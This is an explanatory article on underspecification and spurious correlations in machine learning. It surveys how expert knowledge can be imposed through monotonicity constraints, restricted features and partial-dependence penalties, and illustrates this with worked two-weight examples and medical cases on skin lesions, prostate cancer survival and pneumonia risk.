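# Building expert knowledge into machine learning models: constraints, auxiliary labels and restricted features

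## Why can two equally accurate models behave differently, and what can an expert add?

Machine learning models learn from examples, but examples rarely determine everything that matters about a task. Experts can often supply what is missing. A dermatologist knows that ink on the skin is not a symptom of cancer, and a kidney specialist knows that the hour of a blood test is not a property of the kidney. Several families of techniques use such knowledge to restrict what a model can learn or to give it extra information to learn from. They are needed because of how developers ordinarily train and test models.

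In supervised learning, the most common form of training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with the right answer, called the label. The model is a mathematical function that predicts labels from inputs. A training algorithm changes the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. Because a model can match its examples by memorising them, developers keep part of the data out of training and measure the finished model's accuracy on that part, which is called held-out accuracy.

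Developers usually pick the held-out data at random, so it reflects the same hospitals, cameras and record-keeping habits as the training data. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it will do well at a new hospital or with a new camera. Such a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

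Shifts do the most damage when an input feature is associated with the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. This association is called a spurious correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) constructs an example from restaurant reviews by keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. A model can fit the resulting 4,038 training examples by checking only for ambiance, but it will then misjudge a positive review that praises the food and doesn't mention ambiance. A shortcut is an easily learned feature that a model uses in place of the intended evidence. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, infrequent words and clinical rules of thumb among the shortcuts that researchers have found.

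### Underspecification

A model that reads the whole review and a model that looks for ambiance can get the same held-out score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built their account of unreliable models on this kind of tie. Their definition applies to a pipeline, which the 2022 journal version describes as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. Let F be the set of predictors that a pipeline could return, and let R(f) be the expected loss of a predictor f on data from the training distribution. The predictors whose loss comes close to the best achievable form a subset, F*. With a small tolerance ε, one can write it as

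F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

The pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many distinct predictors. Training returns one of them, and which one can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Held-out accuracy cannot correct the choice because it is about the same for every predictor in F*. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plainer account on Google's research blog, describes a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

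Statisticians call ties between equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, a term that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces to Leo Breiman in 2001. D'Amour and colleagues added the emphasis on how such models behave outside the training distribution. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) proposed a measure of this underspecification. They look for the largest group of models that all have low training and validation loss but disagree with one another on shifted data, and they define the degree of underspecification as that group's share of the whole model class.

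Their example also shows why the missing information has to come from outside the data. Photographs of birds mostly show nature in the background and photographs of cars mostly show streets, so a model can usually predict the right label from either the object or its surroundings. Someone has to add that the label refers to the object's shape. A general preference for shape is not enough, because colour or texture can be a sensible priority for recognising traffic signs or outlining tissue in a medical image.

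### A worked example with two weights

A simple example is a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, x₂ always equals x₁, and the label y equals x₁. The prediction is therefore (w₁ + w₂)x₁, which is correct whenever the weights sum to 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−4, 5) all fit without error, and they also score the same on held-out data from the same source. A correlation this strong is unusual, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that spurious correlations can have a coefficient of one.

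Now let x₂ break away and become independent noise, with both inputs having mean zero and variance 1. For any pair of weights that sums to 1, the prediction misses the label by w₂(x₂ − x₁), and the average squared error is

w₂² × (1 + 1) = 2w₂².

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Squared error in training | Squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

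Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the third model is now twice as bad as one that ignores its inputs.

The starting weights determine which pair training returns. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Since the two inputs are identical, it moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest weights. A start at (0.3, −0.3) leads to (0.8, 0.2), with a later error of 0.08, and a start at (−0.3, 0.3) leads to (0.2, 0.8), with a later error of 1.28. The starting point is arbitrary, and the data have no influence on the difference between the weights.

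An expert who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can fix w₂ at 0, which leaves (1, 0) as the only model with zero training error. If the expert mistakenly said that x₁ was irrelevant, the training error would also be zero, but the constraint would select the worst of the three models. When the training data can't distinguish between models, they also can't show whether the expert is right.

### How far trained models diverge

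D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that use electronic health records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data covered 703,782 patients. They trained 15 models, using three types of recurrent cell (the repeating unit of a network that reads a record in time order) and five random seeds for each. The models performed similarly on the ordinary test set, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised measure of how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms.

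Health records contain both physiological signals, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational ones, such as when staff ordered a test and which panel they chose. Operational signals can predict illness because they reflect clinicians' suspicions and ward routines, but routines differ between hospitals. The researchers therefore altered the records' timing and laboratory panels and compared the models again.

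The spread between the models' average scores widened by only a little over half a point, but individual decisions changed much more. When the researchers shifted early-morning records to the afternoon, a model from one seed changed 1,794 of its decisions and a model from another seed changed 1,970. Only 526 of these changes were common to both, so more than 70 per cent of each model's changes did not occur in the other. A hospital that compared the two models by average score would have little warning that the seed determined which patients' predictions changed with the time of day.

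Random seeds had similar effects in image models. D'Amour and Heller describe fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed and performed almost identically on standard test images. Their accuracy varied orders of magnitude more on some kinds of corrupted image, such as pixelated ones. When retinal photographs came from an unfamiliar type of camera, models that detect eye disease from them varied more than their ordinary test results suggested.

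The most extensive recent seed experiment is Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They trained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of text about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, to find the angle between two lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test combined cities from both. The models' losses before fine-tuning were within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on the combined test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Neither available score predicted this accuracy. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest initial loss were among the 15 best, and models that failed the combined test fitted the fine-tuning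 task as well as those that passed.

The same experiment gives an idea of how much the right outside knowledge can help. In a separate version, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates of every city into the network, and accuracy on the combined test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left accuracy at 0.17. The experimenters know the truth exactly in this synthetic world, so the size of the gain will not carry over to messier tasks.

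Increasing model size may reduce some of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely language models trained from different seeds agree in their word-by-word predictions. They found that larger models' predictions converge again late in training, while smaller models' never do. Such agreement is only partly reassuring. When Yang and Park trained poor models to imitate a good model's predictions on ordinary text, the outputs moved closer together, but accuracy on the combined test stayed at 0.07.

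Seed variation also weakens comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, in medical imaging, two runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin. If so, comparing one run of a new technique with one run of an old one gives little evidence about which technique is better.

### When the shortcut really does help

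In every case so far, a model that avoids the shortcut could have scored as well as one that uses it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural conflict, in which the spurious feature improves held-out accuracy, so the best-scoring model uses it. In their example, doctors draw with surgical ink on the skin around lesions that worry them, so the ink reflects some of their judgement and can help predict the label in the training data.

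Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed the same 130 lesions with and without violet marker. Of the 107 harmless moles, the classifier labelled 90 as harmless without ink and 49 with it. Cropping the marked pictures to the lesion raised the count to 104. Because the lesions were the same each time, the markings almost certainly changed the output. The reason is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. How well ink predicts melanoma varies between image collections. In the 12,563 clinical images of *Global Saliency* (2019), ink appears with 58 per cent of melanomas and 48 per cent of moles, a fairly small difference, but with 74 per cent of basal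 cell carcinomas.

A small change to the two-weight example shows how a constraint can increase error at first but reduce it when the data change. Suppose y equals x₁ + u, where u is a second component with variance 0.25 that x₁ does not contain, and x₂ equals u in the training data. The weights (1, 1) now give zero error. The expert's constraint w₂ = 0 raises the error to 0.25 on both training and held-out data. If x₂ later turns into independent noise of the same variance, the unconstrained model's error rises to 0.5, while the constrained model's error stays at 0.25.

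A constraint reduces held-out accuracy little or not at all if at least one predictor in F*, the set of near-optimal predictors, satisfies it. Underspecification makes this likely because F* is large. Under structural conflict, no predictor in F* satisfies the constraint, so imposing it must lower held-out accuracy. Whether to accept that loss depends on whether the correlation will hold when the model is used. If the ink will always be present and always indicate the same thing, the constraint only makes the model less accurate.

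Skin images also give a rough idea of how much performance a classifier loses when it can't use the background. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, replaced everything outside the lesion with an average background. The classifier's held-out AUC, a ranking score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 86.3 to 81.5. In earlier work, a classifier had reached 71.1 with at least 70 per cent of each image hidden, including the lesion, so the surroundings clearly contain something that predicts the diagnosis.

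It is harder to say how much of the information in the background is spurious. When Bissoto and colleagues tested on a second collection of images, blanking the background lowered the score there too, from 83.5 to 77.1. If the background had helped only through quirks of the first collection, removing it should not have lowered the score on the second. The surrounding skin may hold legitimate evidence, the two collections may share some artefacts, and the lesion outlines in the second collection came from an imperfect automatic method. The researchers also labelled seven artefacts by hand, including ink, rulers and hair, and each correlated only modestly with malignancy. A drop in held-out accuracy after adding a constraint may therefore mean only that the model lost a shortcut, or that it also lost good evidence.

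### Where expert knowledge enters

Experts can intervene at several points in a pipeline, and the points differ in what they require the expert to know.

| Point of entry | Example of an expert's statement | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Response shape | Predicted risk should never fall as this blood value rises | Rules out models that respond in the wrong direction |
| Inputs | The time of day is not evidence | Withholds the feature |
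| Extra labels | This photograph contains ink | Lets the training procedure discourage use of the ink |
| Reasons | These pixels are irrelevant to the diagnosis | Penalises sensitivity to them, for instance through the input gradient |
| Concepts and rules | Judge these named signs first, then diagnose from them | Routes the prediction through the signs |

An expert who withholds an input only needs to know that the whole feature is irrelevant. Marking reasons means looking at individual examples, and providing a set of concepts requires something close to a theory of the task. Experts may also notice a fault only after seeing a model's output. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) starts from this situation and studies what clinicians' experience adds to a prostate cancer model at different degrees of underspecification.

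Any such statement can be imposed as a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint makes violations impossible, as when the designer fixes w₂ at 0. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss, for example λw₂², where λ sets the penalty's strength. In the original two-weight example, both forms give the same solution, (1, 0). This pair has zero error and zero penalty, so it minimises the total loss for any λ above zero, although training may take a long time to reach it if λ is very small.

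In the structural-conflict version, the penalty works against fitting the data. The best value of w₂ is 0.25/(0.25 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 0.25 and still 0.1 when λ is 2.25. A soft constraint in that setting reduces reliance on the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it, and someone has to choose λ. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to that choice because it is always highest with the weakest penalty.

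Soft constraints still have practical advantages. Teney and colleagues wanted models whose sensitivities stayed within the range of natural images, but in early experiments a strict version of this requirement made training too difficult. Models trained easily with a penalty instead, and the penalty also tolerated errors in the description of natural images. This tolerance is useful because expert knowledge is often approximate too.

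### Measuring reliance

Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between members of F*, so developers need other tests to measure a model's reliance on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call these stress tests and describe three types. A shifted test evaluates the model on data from a different distribution, such as images from another clinic. A contrastive test edits the input and checks whether the output changes, as Winkler and colleagues did with the marker pen. This gives the most direct evidence about a particular feature, but only if someone can edit that feature without changing anything else. A stratified test uses unchanged data and reports results separately for subgroups.

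The standard summary of a stratified test is worst-group accuracy, which *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes as the lowest accuracy within any group. The groups usually combine the label with a nuisance factor, a property of the input that should not affect the prediction. For example, waterbirds and landbirds photographed against water or land form four groups. If 95 per cent of the pictures show a bird against its usual background, a model that uses only the background will have an average accuracy of 95 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Someone has to identify and label the nuisance factor first, so the measure will miss a shortcut that nobody thought of. It is also noisy when the smallest group has few examples.

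These tests take effort, so researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy under shift without labelled examples from the new setting. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail on datasets whose subgroups arise from a strong spurious correlation. On subgroups without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Because the methods fail where reliance on a shortcut is the main concern, developers still have to run the tests themselves.

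## How can a model be made to respond in the direction experts expect?

Experts often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A cancer specialist expects survival to become less likely as a tumour's stage rises, and a lender expects the risk of default to rise with total debt. A monotonicity constraint builds this knowledge into a model by requiring that the output never fall (or never rise) as a given input rises, with the other inputs held fixed.

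Formally, a model f with inputs x₁, …, x_d is non-decreasing in xᵢ if, for any two values a ≤ b and any setting of the other inputs,

f(x₁, …, a, …, x_d) ≤ f(x₁, …, b, …, x_d).

Reversing the second inequality gives a non-increasing model, which a designer can also obtain by feeding in −xᵢ instead of xᵢ. Most constraints are partial, covering only the inputs whose direction of effect the expert knows. For example, researchers constrain only eight of the 280 features in Blog Feedback, a standard test dataset.

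The definition limits what the technique can repair in two ways. It permits a flat response, so a model that ignores an input still satisfies a constraint on it. It also describes changing one input while the others stay fixed, even if that never happens in the data.

### Non-negative weights and the problem of convexity

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results with a constant and passes each sum through an activation, a fixed function that is usually curved or bent. The simplest way to make the network non-decreasing is to allow only weights of zero or more and only activations that never decrease as their input rises. Raising an input then can't lower any sum in the first layer, so it can't lower that layer's outputs, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Ordinary training would push some weights below zero, so designers let the algorithm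 adjust an unrestricted number v and use |v| or v² as the weight.

When only some inputs are constrained, the designer can send the others through a separate, ordinary network and feed its outputs into the network with non-negative weights. Changing a constrained input doesn't affect those outputs, so the guarantee still holds.

A network with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions if its activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which most current networks use. ReLU outputs max(0, z) for a sum z. It is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying a non-decreasing convex function, such as ReLU, to a convex one. The network can therefore represent a risk that climbs ever more steeply, but not one that climbs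 and then levels off.

A small example shows the cost. Suppose the targets are 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and suppose a convex function f misses each of them by at most e. Convexity requires the middle value to be no higher than the average of the outer two, so

1 − e ≤ f(1) ≤ (f(0) + f(2))/2 ≤ (e + 1 + e)/2 = 0.5 + e.

So e is at least 0.25. The line 0.25 + 0.5x reaches this bound, with an error of 0.25 at all three points. Although the targets never decrease, more data or a larger network will not reduce the error.

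Designers long avoided the problem by using bounded activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe two drawbacks. The gradient is close to zero where the curve is flat, so training slows or stalls, and non-negative weights make the network more sensitive to its starting values. The network's output is also bounded, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the range of the training data.

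Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) make ReLU usable again by dividing the units in each layer among three activations derived from a single one. For ReLU, these are the function itself, its point reflection −ReLU(−z), and a bounded function built from the same parts. The point reflection equals min(0, z), which bends downwards instead of upwards. It can fit the example above, since 1 + min(0, x − 1) equals 0, 1 and 1 at the three points.

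Sartor and colleagues showed that the bounded activation is unnecessary. They proved that a network with non-negative weights, three hidden layers and an output layer can match any non-decreasing function on any finite set of points if its activations level off on alternating sides from one layer to the next. ReLU levels off on the left and its reflection levels off on the right, so alternating the two meets this condition. An earlier guarantee for ReLU-type designs needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Another, with a fixed depth of four layers, covered only activations that jump from one value to another.

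To build the function, the proof first sorts the data points by target value. Units in the first layer separate pairs of points with tilted planes, and the second layer combines these divisions into regions. In the third layer, each point has a unit that switches on for exactly those points whose targets are at least as high as its own. The output layer then adds the increase from each target to the next. Because the targets are sorted, every increase is zero or more, so the output weights satisfy the constraint. For the targets 0, 1 and 1, the network adds increases of 1 and 0.

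The theorem concerns what a network can represent, and training may still fail to find it. Sartor and colleagues point out that some designs covered by their results can start with a gradient of zero everywhere. Their own layer avoids restricting the weights at all. It sends x through the activation for positive weights and −x for negative ones:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights and σ is the activation. When x rises, σ(−x) cannot rise, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns this into a contribution that cannot fall.

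Greater flexibility also has a drawback that the theorem doesn't address. If a network can represent every non-decreasing function, the training algorithm could select any of them. The constraint rules out models that respond in the wrong direction, but the choice among the remaining models is as arbitrary as before.

### Min-max networks, lattices and trees

Joseph Sill proposed a different solution in 1998, the min-max network. It consists of groups of planes with non-negative slopes, and it takes the highest plane within each group and then the lowest of the group results. Neither step can make the output fall when an input rises. The maximum produces upward bends and the minimum produces downward ones, so the network isn't limited to convex functions. With one group containing the plane x and another containing the constant 1, the network computes min(x, 1), which again fits the three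 targets exactly. Training can be awkward because only one plane determines the output at any input, so the others receive no gradient from that example.

A lattice model stores output values at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs scaled from 0 to 1, it needs four stored values, θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁, where the first digit gives the position on x₁. The slope in the direction of x₁ is

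(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This is never negative if θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, and those two inequalities don't constrain the response to x₂. Lattices therefore handle partial constraints directly. But each extra input doubles the number of corners, so a lattice with 20 inputs has more than a million. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices.

Boosted trees, which are popular for tables of data, make predictions by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the examples, using one feature at a time, and gives every final group, or leaf, a value. To keep the prediction from decreasing as a feature increases, the algorithm rejects any split on that feature that would give the lower side a higher value than the upper side.

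This check isn't enough by itself. Suppose a split on total debt gives a predicted risk of 2 for low debt and 4 for high debt. A later split on employment could give part of the low-debt group a value of 5. For those people, more debt would reduce the predicted risk from 5 to 4. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, prevents this by taking the midpoint of the two original values, here 3, and keeping all later values on the low-debt side at or below it and all later values on the high-debt side at or above it. A sum of non-decreasing trees is also non-decreasing, so the whole model satisfies the constraint. These bounds also exclude some trees that would satisfy the constraint, but later trees can correct part of the resulting error.

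scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints*, an example from a standard machine learning library, shows the effect on artificial data. The target generally rises with one feature and falls with another, but also contains smaller variations. Without constraints the model follows these variations, and with constraints it follows the general trend. Some of the variations in the example are not random, however, so the constraint smooths away real structure as well as noise.

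Sartor and colleagues compared several constructions on the same datasets. In the table below, COMPAS is a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and the last column shows errors in predicting cars' fuel economy.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy (%) | Heart disease accuracy (%) | Fuel economy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5 | – | – |
| Penalty followed by certification | 68.8 | – | – |
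| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 89 | 10.31 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 86 | 13.34 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 75 | 10.14 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 | 89 | 8.37 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 94 | 7.34 |

The choice of construction hardly matters on COMPAS, where all seven methods are within two percentage points of one another, but it matters more on the other two datasets. All seven methods guarantee monotonicity, so the results don't show how much the constraint itself lowers accuracy.

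### Penalties and certification

All the constructions so far are hard constraints. The soft version leaves the network unrestricted and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the response has the wrong slope. For an input that should never lower the output, the penalty is typically

λ × the average of max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ) over a set of points,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the model's response and λ is again the penalty's strength. The term is zero wherever the slope has the right sign.

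Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues, in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, penalised pairs of predictions instead of slopes. In one task, the network predicted how much oxygen dissolves in seawater, which increases with pressure. They copied each measurement with the pressure raised by 5 and 10 decibars and the temperature and salinity unchanged. Whenever the network predicted less oxygen at the higher pressure, the size of the drop counted towards the loss. Across experiments with small or deliberately corrupted datasets, which also tested a penalty for implausible values, predictions improved by 4 to 42.7 per cent, with an average of 19.5 per cent.

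A penalty acts only at the points where the developer computes it, usually the training examples. The model may still respond in the wrong direction between those points or outside their range, where a distribution shift would move the inputs. Developers can check for this by certifying the trained network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so a solver can search the whole permitted input range for a piece with the wrong slope. If it finds one, the developer increases λ and trains again. Once the solver finds none, the network is guaranteed to respond in the right direction throughout that range, as it would be under a hard constraint. Sartor and colleagues warn that certification can require too much computation to be practical.

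### From direction to functional form

Sometimes an expert knows the shape of a relationship as well as its direction. For example, engineers know that concrete's strength increases roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its age in days. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) developed a soft constraint for such knowledge in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*.

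Partial dependence is a model's average response to one feature or a small set of features. To compute it at a value v, one sets the feature to v in all N examples, leaves everything else as it was and averages the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of example i).

The expert supplies the form of the curve, such as φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁ for concrete. The numbers φ₀ and φ₁ can come from the expert or from the data. Training then minimises

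(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average squared gap between PD and the expert's curve.

When φ₀ and φ₁ are unknown, the algorithm alternates between adjusting the network to the curve and adjusting the curve to the network.

The developer also chooses where to compare the two curves. Claes and colleagues tried comparing them at the feature values in the training data and at evenly spaced values across the whole range in which the model might later be used. The second option applies the expert's knowledge where there are no examples, and it accounts for most of the method's success.

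The researchers predicted concrete strength using a dataset of 1,030 samples, training on only 25, 50 or 100 of them. When the test samples covered the same ages as the training samples, the constraint reduced errors most with the smallest training sets, and the advantage disappeared as data increased. In a harder test, they trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on 706 older samples. Ordinary networks did badly, but networks with the constraint applied at evenly spaced points were nearly as accurate as in the easier test. Applying the constraint only at the training ages gave little or no benefit. The researchers found the same pattern when they predicted the acidity of inland waters from alkalinity and other properties.

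Results on synthetic problems were similar. In one problem with correlated features, networks constrained at the training values needed 50 examples to match the accuracy of ordinary networks with 300. In another, the constraint made little difference because it described a linear effect that the ordinary network learned from the data alone.

Claes and colleagues also used the method for forecasting. They trained networks to predict the motion of a damped pendulum and constrained the average effect of its angle on its acceleration to follow a sine curve. When the constraint used the true curve at evenly spaced angles, networks trained on 25 recorded swings were about as accurate as unconstrained networks trained on 50. The constrained networks also predicted better when the pendulum started at angles outside the training range.

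The distribution shift in these experiments comes from inputs outside the training range, where the relationship the expert described still holds. The experiments show that functional knowledge helps a model extrapolate. They do not test its effect on spurious correlations, because none of them includes a shortcut that works in training and fails in use.

An average can also hide opposite responses. Suppose the prediction is x₁x₂, and x₂ is 1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, although the prediction rises with x₁ in one half and falls in the other. Claes and colleagues acknowledge this and propose, as future work, constraining the curves for individual examples. A monotonicity constraint already applies to every example, so it is stricter about direction than a constraint on the average, though it specifies less about the shape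 of the curve.

### Prostate cancer survival

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* examines whether clinicians' directional knowledge improves a medical model. The researchers used US records of 85,432 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation therapy. The task was to predict from 23 features whether each patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9 per cent were.

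Five clinicians answered a survey on how each feature affects survival when everything else stays the same. The researchers kept the features for which a majority agreed on the direction of the effect and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. Nine remained: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and two grades describing how abnormal the tumour cells look. The researchers then imposed a hard constraint in XGBoost so that predicted survival could never rise as any of the nine increased.

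They measured performance mainly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the AUC in the skin-lesion results but on a scale from 0 to 1. In this task, it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died. After training on 68,345 patients, the models with and without constraints both had an AUROC of 0.77.

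Their responses differed, however. In the unconstrained model, predicted survival rose and fell as tumour stage, PSA or one of the cell grades increased. This happened even where there were plenty of patients, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. In the constrained model, predicted survival declined steadily instead.

The researchers varied the degree of underspecification by repeating the comparison with 18 training sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved performance only with 100 or 200 patients. From 300 upwards, the two kinds of model scored about the same. They still differed in their individual predictions, in how they ranked patients and in how much weight they gave each feature. These differences all shrank at first as the samples grew, but then levelled off well above zero.

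One would expect this if some of the near-optimal models already followed the clinicians' directions. The choice of directions still mattered, since reversing all nine lowered performance at every training size. The data therefore contained some information about the directions, but not enough for a model to learn smooth and consistent responses without constraints.

A separate experiment tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model as the better one. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For every patient they saw two bar charts, one from each model, showing the five most influential features and how far each raised or lowered the prediction. They chose the constrained model in 47.7 per cent of the 216 comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2). They therefore showed no overall preference, even though the researchers had selected pairs of models with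 large differences.

The researchers emphasise that the more the two models' charts differed for a patient, the more often the clinician chose the constrained model. Each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). This is fairly weak evidence that clinicians can detect the constraint, because only one clinician judged each patient and the participants were about equally confident whichever model they chose. The charts may also have been unsuitable for the task. They explain one patient's prediction at a time, while a violation of monotonicity appears only when a feature varies.

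The test set was a random 20 per cent of the patients in the same records. The study did not test the model on data from another hospital system or a later period, or under any other distribution shift. It shows that developers can correct implausible responses without losing held-out accuracy, but not that the corrected model is more reliable under such shifts.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The data can also show the wrong direction for a reason that a constraint doesn't remove. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a US project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One system learned readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

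Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, but they had no good way to find other problems like it.

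Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. This type of model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so an expert can inspect every curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns the original team had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

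A sign constraint could require that a history of asthma never lower predicted risk. In logistic regression, asthma has a single weight. Without the constraint, the fitted weight would be negative, so the best permitted value is zero. The constrained model is the same as one trained without the asthma feature. It no longer directly lowers the predicted risk of asthmatic patients, but it doesn't identify them as high-risk either. Caruana and colleagues say that their risk is much higher without hospital care. The constraint can't recover the size of that effect because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could redraw the asthma curve by hand to make it positive. The size of the correction would then come from the expert's judgement instead of the data.

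The underlying problem is that the label records who died after receiving the usual care, while the hospital wanted to know who would die without admission. The asthma pattern is correct for patients who receive the usual care, so Caruana (2022), in the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, judged the unrepaired model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. Held-out accuracy also measures how well a model predicts deaths after the usual care, so correcting the model to predict deaths without admission would probably lower its measured accuracy.

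A monotonicity constraint is much better suited to another fault in the same pneumonia model. Predicted risk drops for patients over 100, probably because there were very few of them and the curve followed chance variation. Requiring that risk never fall with age removes the drop. Here the expert's knowledge makes up for scarce data, whereas with asthma it contradicts a strong and real pattern in the data.

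Many medical measurements have no single direction of effect on risk. In the pneumonia data, both very low and very high heart rates raised the risk, as did low and high body temperatures. The way data are coded can also cause problems. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91 per cent of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it to be normal. A monotonicity constraint would have treated these patients as having the lowest heart rates.

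### When correlated features undo the constraint

Requiring the correct direction may not change how much a model relies on a shortcut. In the two-weight example, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the training data without error. If an expert requires both weights to be non-negative, this excludes the pair (−4, 5), whose squared error after the shift would be 50, and limits that error to 2. But the constraint still allows every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A model whose training ended at (0.2, 0.8) already satisfies the constraint and would still rely mostly on the wrong feature.

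If the expert knew that the response to x₁ had a slope of exactly 1, a partial-dependence constraint would select (1, 0). Every pair would still qualify if the expert knew only that the response was a straight line and the slope had to be estimated from the data.

Correlated features cause a more serious problem when the data contradict the expert. Suppose a dataset contains the same quantity twice, the label falls by 1 whenever the quantity rises by 1, and the expert says the prediction must not fall as the quantity rises. If the constraint covers only the first copy, the weights (0, −1) satisfy it and fit the data perfectly, as do (2, −3). Either model is non-decreasing in the first copy when the second is held fixed, but the copies always move together, so the prediction still falls whenever the quantity rises.

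InterpretML is an open-source library for interpretable models. In *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion thread, Garve asked its developers to add monotonicity constraints to the library's explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model built from small trees. The developers replied that when they enforced constraints during training, models tended to use correlated features to get around them. Rich Caruana, who works on the library, added that correlations are common in complex datasets and that the problem affects every learning method. The thread gives no measurements, so it is unclear how large the effect usually is.

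Garve's own test used 10,000 random examples in which the label was the sum of two features, and a copy of the first was included as a third feature. The model split the first feature's importance equally between the original and the copy, so each had half the importance of the second feature. Garve concluded that correlated features cause trouble with or without constraints and that users should deal with the correlation themselves.

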